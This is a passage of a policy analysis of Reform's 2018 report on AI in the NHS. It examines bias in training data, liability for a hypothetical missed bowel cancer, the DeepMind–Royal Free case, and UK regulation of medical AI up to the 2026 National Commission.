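The law offered clinicians only limited help. Hemingway welcomed clause 98 of the Data Protection Bill, which gave people a right to know the reasoning behind the processing of their data. But section 98 of the Act that Parliament passed later in 2018 applies only to the intelligence services. The GDPR's rules on explaining automated decisions mainly concern decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so they would usually not apply to a program that advises a GP.

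Published test results might have given clinicians more of what they needed. A GP who knew that the bowel program missed half of cancers in people under 50 would have good reason to ignore a low score for a woman of 42, even without knowing how the program had produced it. Hemingway supported publishing the results. Harwich agreed that presentation mattered and doubted that the abstract of a journal article would reassure many patients.

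### Bias, and who would inspect the data

Harwich and Laycock trace bias to the people who choose which records to use, what to label and which errors to tolerate. These people can build an unfair assumption into a system without meaning to, and the system may then apply it to thousands of patients. As Dent-Spargo reported, preventing bias is much easier than removing it from the data later.

Removing bias from the data is difficult partly because the data do not show what unbiased data would look like. Suppose that 1,000 people under 50 reported bowel symptoms, their GPs sent 200 for a colonoscopy, and 8 of those had cancer. The records would show 8 cancers per 1,000 people. The true figure would be 40 if the other 800 had cancer at the same rate as the 200, but 8 if the GPs had referred every patient with cancer.

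The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because GPs notice some warning signs but miss others. A developer who corrects the data has to choose a figure, but can choose it carefully and explain the choice. With the program's threshold at 3 per cent, or 30 per 1,000, the average patient in this group would be referred if the figure were 40 per 1,000 but not if it were 8.

Leaving out a sensitive factor does not necessarily prevent bias. Hemingway told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that algorithms for predicting heart disease that ignored social factors had disadvantaged the people at highest risk. King wanted data from many places, so that an algorithm would not learn only from one hospital's patients. Hudson said bias was an old problem in medical research, and that an independent committee already checked for it when researchers applied to use the GP records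 his agency held.

Recommendations 13 and 14 would have had the MHRA inspect the training data and test them for bias. That seems to contradict Hudson's statement to the MPs that the agency's job was to regulate the algorithm "rather than the data that it is run on", a point he later repeated. But earlier in the same hearing, he had agreed that data and algorithm could not be separated, because developers needed data both to build an algorithm and to run it.

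The contradiction is smaller than it looks because Hudson was answering questions about data standards and data protection, and the data a program is run on are different from the data used to train it. The MHRA could also demand a company's test results if a problem arose. Under its guidance, however, the MHRA does not generally regulate data or databases, and it leaves developers to consider whether their data are good enough. Harwich and Laycock were therefore proposing a new regulatory task.

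Recommendation 13 also faced a practical obstacle. It refers to the MHRA's "certification procedure", but notified bodies assessed the riskier devices and makers certified the rest. The MHRA would have needed to make the notified bodies inspect training data, or start doing so itself. No outsider examined class I software before sale, so there was no existing check to add an inspection to.

Other bodies were responsible for data protection, but protecting data is different from checking whether it will produce a fair algorithm. A hospital can obtain records lawfully and keep them secure, yet still have too few young patients in them. *Regulating algorithms in healthcare the GDPR and IVDR in practice* (2024), from the PHG Foundation, a health-policy think tank in Cambridge, describes the same division between specialists who treat algorithms as data and those who treat them as medical devices,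 two approaches that have traditionally been separate.

Harwich told the MPs that she did not want a "mega-big algorithm regulator". She thought some principles could be general, but each sector should have its own rules and build on the bodies it already had. Her argument is persuasive for medicine, where a regulator needs to understand the consequences of a missed cancer as well as how software works. But relying on existing bodies makes recommendations 13 and 14 more important, because each body can do its own job properly and still leave the training data to another.

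### Who answers for a missed diagnosis

Harwich and Laycock left liability with the doctor, but warned that staff may follow a machine against their own judgement. They also recommended that companies be held accountable for system failures. These positions are compatible in some cases but not all.

Suppose a 42-year-old woman tells her GP that she has been bleeding. The GP considers an urgent referral, but the bowel program puts her risk at 0.8 per cent and advises against it, so the GP treats her for piles. Ten months later, a surgeon finds bowel cancer.

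The GP would be at fault for typing in the wrong symptoms, but under recommendation 15 the company should answer for a system failure, such as a faulty update that mixed up two patients' blood tests. Both could be at fault, and a court can hold a doctor and a company liable for the same injury. King accepted part of this at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee hearing. He saw the clinician as central to the decision, but said DeepMind should be "absolutely liable" if it failed to make sure its algorithms worked and to monitor them.

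In this case, the GP entered everything correctly and the software ran as designed. The program underestimated the patient's risk because doctors had examined so few people of her age. PHG Foundation's *Regulating algorithms in healthcare* names two kinds of liability that might apply. For clinical negligence, she would have to show that her GP fell below the standard of a competent GP, and many competent GPs might have trusted a program that the NHS had bought. Under strict product liability, she would have to prove that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. The law was also unsettled in 2018 on whether software sold on its own counted as a product.

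Hudson's evidence helps her somewhat. He said that a developer must take responsibility for a product's accuracy when people use it as instructed. But accuracy is an average, so if the company promised that its program would catch 90 per cent of cancers, and it did, hers was among the 10 per cent it was expected to miss. Recommendation 15 does not specify whether biased training data counts as a "system failure". If it does not, she may have nobody to claim against. Recommendation 13 would at least have made it easier to find out why her score was so low.

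The GP's first thought was right, and Harwich and Laycock had this danger in mind when they warned about following machines. The guidelines in recommendation 16 could require GPs to refer any patient who worries them, whatever the score, which would have helped this woman. But the program could then add referrals and would seldom prevent one, so much of the saving that might have justified buying it would be lost.

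Doctors would also need to know what happens when they overrule the software. In research for *Patient AI*, by the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a London charity, an NHS clinical chair described a patient who had asked who was responsible if a radiologist overruled an AI system that was right. If a GP ignores a high score and misses a cancer, the warning remains in the patient's record, whereas ignoring a low score leads at worst to an unnecessary colonoscopy. Fear of being sued would therefore push GPs to refer more patients, even if the law left the decision entirely to them.

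Continuous learning would make all of this harder to prove, because the program might have changed many times by the time the surgeon found the cancer. Unless the company had kept the version her GP used, nobody could rerun her case to see what had gone wrong.

Harwich added a written note on liability to the transcript of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee hearing. She wanted AI to follow the same procedures as other medical products, with a clear way to recall it and liability attached. She also asked the MPs how much influence insurance companies would have over who was liable, but did not suggest an answer. They might have a good deal. An insurer could refuse to cover a GP who used a program without a CE mark, or charge a company more if it would not describe its training data. Neither step would require a new law, but an insurer would be acting to reduce its own payouts,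 and the woman in this case might still get nothing.

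## How the report was received and what followed up to 2026

Reform published *Thinking on its own* on 11 January 2018. Norman Lamb, a former health minister who chaired the Commons Science and Technology Committee, wrote the foreword. Five days later his committee took evidence on algorithms in healthcare, and he invited Harwich to speak first because she had just produced a report.

Lamb also praised the report at its launch for setting out practical steps, according to Postelnicu in *Report sets out ‘practical way forward’ for the NHS to harness AI*. But he called the NHS's digital capability "a million miles away" from what AI would need. His support helped Harwich and Laycock reach MPs, but it was hardly an independent judgement of their work.

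NHS Digital replied on 12 January through Daniel Ray, its director of data, whom Harwich and Laycock had interviewed. "To harness the power of AI, we need to get the data right," he said. As evidence of progress, NHS Digital (2018) pointed to its existing Data Quality Maturity Index, which checked core items such as the NHS number, date of birth, postcode and consultant. NHS Digital was "encouraging" partners to use the index, but Ray did not respond to Harwich and Laycock's request to make submissions compulsory.

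Ray also asked whether an algorithm that worked in one group of patients would work in another, a good question that could not be answered using the index.

### What the press stressed

Each publication focused on what mattered to its readers. ITPro's *NHS England urged to adopt AI to boost digital efforts* covered mainly purchasing, paper files and the idea that suppliers should be held responsible for failures. Flood (2018), in *AI could really help the NHS*, wrote for people who work in government technology and focused on Ray's reply. Harwich had spoken at the publisher's AI conference the year before.

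Pulse opened its coverage with "reticence" about sharing data. It reminded GPs that the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 had affected 600 practices, and reported that the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, had "serious concerns" about a planned new scheme to extract GP records. Digital Health printed all 16 recommendations and interviewed Harwich, who said it was vital to build ethics into the technology.

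The coverage mostly repeated the report's claims. The sharpest criticism came from two readers who commented on Digital Health's article. Both wrote about a case that the body of the report does not discuss.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients for an app called Streams, which alerts staff to acute kidney injury (sudden damage to the kidneys). King told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the condition killed about 40,000 people a year in England and that a quarter of cases were preventable. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office ruled that the trust had not complied with the Data Protection Act. King said the office was mainly concerned that patients' records were used to test the software and that patients were not told enough about it.

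Harwich told Digital Health that the response of DeepMind and the trust was "quite courageous", because both had admitted they were wrong. One reader objected that they did so only after the regulator had ruled against them, and apparently suffered no penalty. The reader had a point, and DeepMind was also one of the companies whose staff had helped with Harwich's report. King, however, described real changes, including leaflets on wards and staff explaining the work to people in shopping centres.

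Digital Health called the Streams project an AI trial. The other reader pointed out that Streams used no AI, only the NHS's standard formula for detecting kidney injury from blood results and age. King had told MPs the same thing eight days earlier. Thompson and Morgan repeated the mistake in 2020, writing in *Ethical barriers to artificial intelligence in the national health service* that the trust's data was used to develop an AI application.

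The report's Recommendation 12 would have made organisations publish what data they used and why, which is close to what the Royal Free failed to do. But it covered only AI applications, so it would not have applied to Streams.

### Did the report influence anyone?

Harwich's evidence to Lamb's committee is a documented route from the report to policymakers. Similarities with later documents do not by themselves show influence. The government's initial code of conduct for health technology, published later in 2018, dealt with data handling, transparency and accountability, as did *Thinking on its own* and much other writing about medical AI at the time. Thompson and Morgan covered the same themes and cited Lamb's committee and the RSA, but not Reform.

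Some of the report's proposals were already under way or came from elsewhere. The proposal on interoperability came from the Wachter review. Recommendation 11 asked the MHRA and NHS Digital to write a framework for safe AI, but five days after publication Hudson told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the two bodies were already preparing guidance together.

Harwich herself had a more direct effect on later work. In December 2018 Reform published *Making NHS data work for everyone*, her report with Rose Lasko-Skinner on how the NHS should share in the value of its data. She later joined the NHS AI Lab, a national programme for bringing AI into the health service. Nix, Onisiforou and Painter thanked her and other Lab staff for reviewing parts of their report on healthcare workers' confidence in AI.

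Many of the bodies that Harwich and Laycock addressed did not last. At least seven of the 16 recommendations called for action by NHS Digital, which merged into NHS England in February 2023. The 44 regional partnerships had also gone by then. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the health department. Nobody was left responsible for the recommendations, so a fair test is whether the changes happened, whoever made them.

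### Records that different systems can exchange

Harwich and Laycock wanted every supplier of health IT to build in interoperability. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 partly achieves this by allowing the government to apply mandatory information standards to IT suppliers. Before that, the NHS relied largely on contracts to make suppliers comply.

In February 2025 the data and technology working group advising the government on its long-term plan for the NHS told the Health Secretary that IT still varied widely between organisations and that progress with electronic patient records "can be slow" (*10 Year Health Plan working group*, 2025). The group blamed much of the variation on poor management of the market, bad decisions about technology and short-term funding.

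The four hospitals that treated King's son had not linked his records. The group proposed a single patient record that would combine information from every part of the health and care system. Its vision for 2035 included giving every clinician immediate access to the complete record of the person they were treating.

### Access to data and a fair return

Harwich and Laycock asked for a list of datasets that companies could use to train AI, and for national rules on what the NHS should get in return. This request has also been partly met.

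In April 2025, the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, announced a Health Data Research Service with up to £600 million in funding. The service is meant to give researchers one place to apply for NHS data. This goes well beyond a list, and it addresses the confusing approval process more directly than the chatbot Harwich and Laycock suggested.

The health department addressed the NHS's return on its data in five principles published in 2019. Under these, NHS organisations should agree fair terms, for themselves and for the NHS as a whole, and should not give any company exclusive use of data. This met part of the request, since a trust negotiating with a large company could now point to a national policy. But the principles did not set a price, and "fair terms" was open to wide interpretation because nobody knew how much the data was worth. Postelnicu reported that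 Keith McNeil, a former chief clinical information officer for health and care, had told Lamb's committee in 2017 that it could be worth "billions".

Public trust remained a problem. In 2021 NHS Digital tried again to collect GP records for planning and research, but postponed the scheme after doctors and privacy campaigners objected. In 2025 the 10 Year Health Plan data and technology working group wanted a continuing public campaign to "humanise the value of data". It also wanted to use the Federated Data Platform more. This software connects information from different NHS systems, and the group said using it more would mean overcoming some campaigners' objections to its supplier, the American company Palantir. Lamb had described a worry at the launch that the public would see foreign companies taking the benefit, and that worry remained.

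### Regulation of medical AI

The MHRA spent years preparing new rules. It set up a programme to change how it regulated software and AI, and in September 2025 it launched an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Commission made 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

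Accepting recommendations within twenty-six days is quick, but carrying them out is much harder. HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) reports that in an earlier round, the government accepted only "in principle" that the MHRA should have a long-term funding commitment for this work.

**The device classification rules have not been tightened.** Hudson had expected new European regulations to end self-certification for many algorithms. Those regulations took full effect in 2021, after Britain had left the EU, and Great Britain kept rules based on the older European ones, so the problem remained. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's view that makers still declare many AI products to be class I, and that this limits understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. The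 MHRA plans to consult on classification in 2027.

**Monitoring has been partly addressed.** Since June 2025, makers of devices sold in Great Britain have had stricter legal duties to track how their products perform after sale. The Commission wanted to go further, with AI devices monitored throughout their working lives. It also proposed a staged authorisation for new models, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to L-plates for learner drivers. A hospital would first use the model under close supervision, and the maker would get fuller authorisation only after showing that the model worked safely there.

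This is a sensible answer to Hemingway's complaint that studies gave little evidence of whether patients benefited, but it depends on hospitals being able to supervise the software. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that carried out research for the Commission, said the "real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to do so.

Hudson had no solution for software that keeps changing. The Commission recommended that the MHRA let makers plan changes in advance and get them authorised. In the bowel cancer example, the company might say beforehand that it would retrain the program on more patients under 50, and specify the tests the new version would have to pass. The MHRA promised draft guidance on changes by December 2026, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).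 The MHRA also opened a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out regulatory methods with developers, to test monitoring after release.

Work on bias is partly done. The UK government set up a review of equity in medical devices because of evidence that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure oxygen in the blood, could be less accurate on darker skin, as it explained in *Government response to the report of the equity in medical devices* (2024). In *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the MHRA takes the position that existing safety requirements already cover bias in AI and that makers must document their evidence. It also promises guidance.

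That falls short of the inspection of training data that Harwich and Laycock asked for, because a maker's documents may not reveal a gap the maker never noticed. But the Commission treated health equity as a critical part of safety and performance, which gives the MHRA a reason to ask harder questions.

HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and that 73 per cent of respondents disagreed that the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls tend to have a complaint or an interest, so the figure probably overstates discontent among NHS staff as a whole, but it still suggests a lack of confidence in the framework.

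### Liability

**The law on liability is not settled.** Members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare had agreed by their second meeting that uncertainty over liability was a "significant blocker" to the adoption of AI, according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*.

The Commission wanted makers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators to share responsibility. Contracts between a maker and a hospital would state which risks each had to control. The Commission also wanted fines for makers that broke the rules, which is close to Reform's request that technology companies answer for failures as device makers do.

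However, a fine goes to the state, and a contract between a company and a hospital does not necessarily help an injured patient. The Commission asked the health department to bring organisations together to make sure patients had access to redress, but meetings alone would not provide redress to the woman whose bowel cancer the program missed.

Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing negligence claims, welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame for risks they cannot control. But it was disappointed that the Commission did not specifically recommend updating product liability law. Medical Protection's members would benefit if more of the blame went to software companies, but it is right that the omission leaves open the hardest question, which is how much of the blame those companies should bear.

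The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers chaired by the Master of the Rolls, was soon due to publish a legal statement on harm from AI, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. The taskforce had already confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient cannot sue the software. The statement would explain existing law, which only Parliament or the courts can change.

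### Guidance for staff, and whether AI saved them time

Harwich and Laycock expected AI to relieve staff of paperwork, and by 2025 there was some evidence from GP surgeries that it could. In a three-month trial, more than 200 clinicians in 53 surgeries used software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes, covering 9,000 consultations. They said it let them listen better, and it saved an estimated one to two minutes per patient, according to the 10 Year Health Plan data and technology working group.

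The saving is plausible, but the trial was small. The 200 clinicians used the software in 9,000 consultations over three months, which is 45 each, or fewer than four a week. At the estimated rate, each clinician saved between 45 and 90 minutes in total. A GP who used it for 25 patients a day would save 25 to 50 minutes daily. The saving per consultation might not hold at that level of use, because clinicians may have tried the new tool on the consultations that suited it best.

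These products mostly fall outside medical device rules. HTN reported that the MHRA does not regulate software that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review, and that it advises users to consider carefully what they need for safe deployment. This leaves much of the checking to the surgery. Suggested codes need particular attention because if a tired GP accepts a wrong one, it enters the patient's record and may later be used to train another system.

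**Guidance for staff is partly done.** NHS England published guidance on note-taking software in April 2025, but Recommendation 16 was about tools that advise on a diagnosis or treatment. In September 2026 the Commission was still saying that professionals needed clarity about their responsibilities for these tools (Bone, 2026, *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*). It proposed resources to help hospitals and surgeries judge whether they were ready to use a particular product, and said that frontline staff should not carry "the full weight" of responsibility once it was introduced.

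Written guidance may not be enough to protect a clinician's judgement, because a GP with ten minutes per patient needs time as well as permission to disagree with the software. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, warns that keeping a "human in the loop" can become superficial when the system has in practice already made the decision. Harwich and Laycock had the same worry in 2018.
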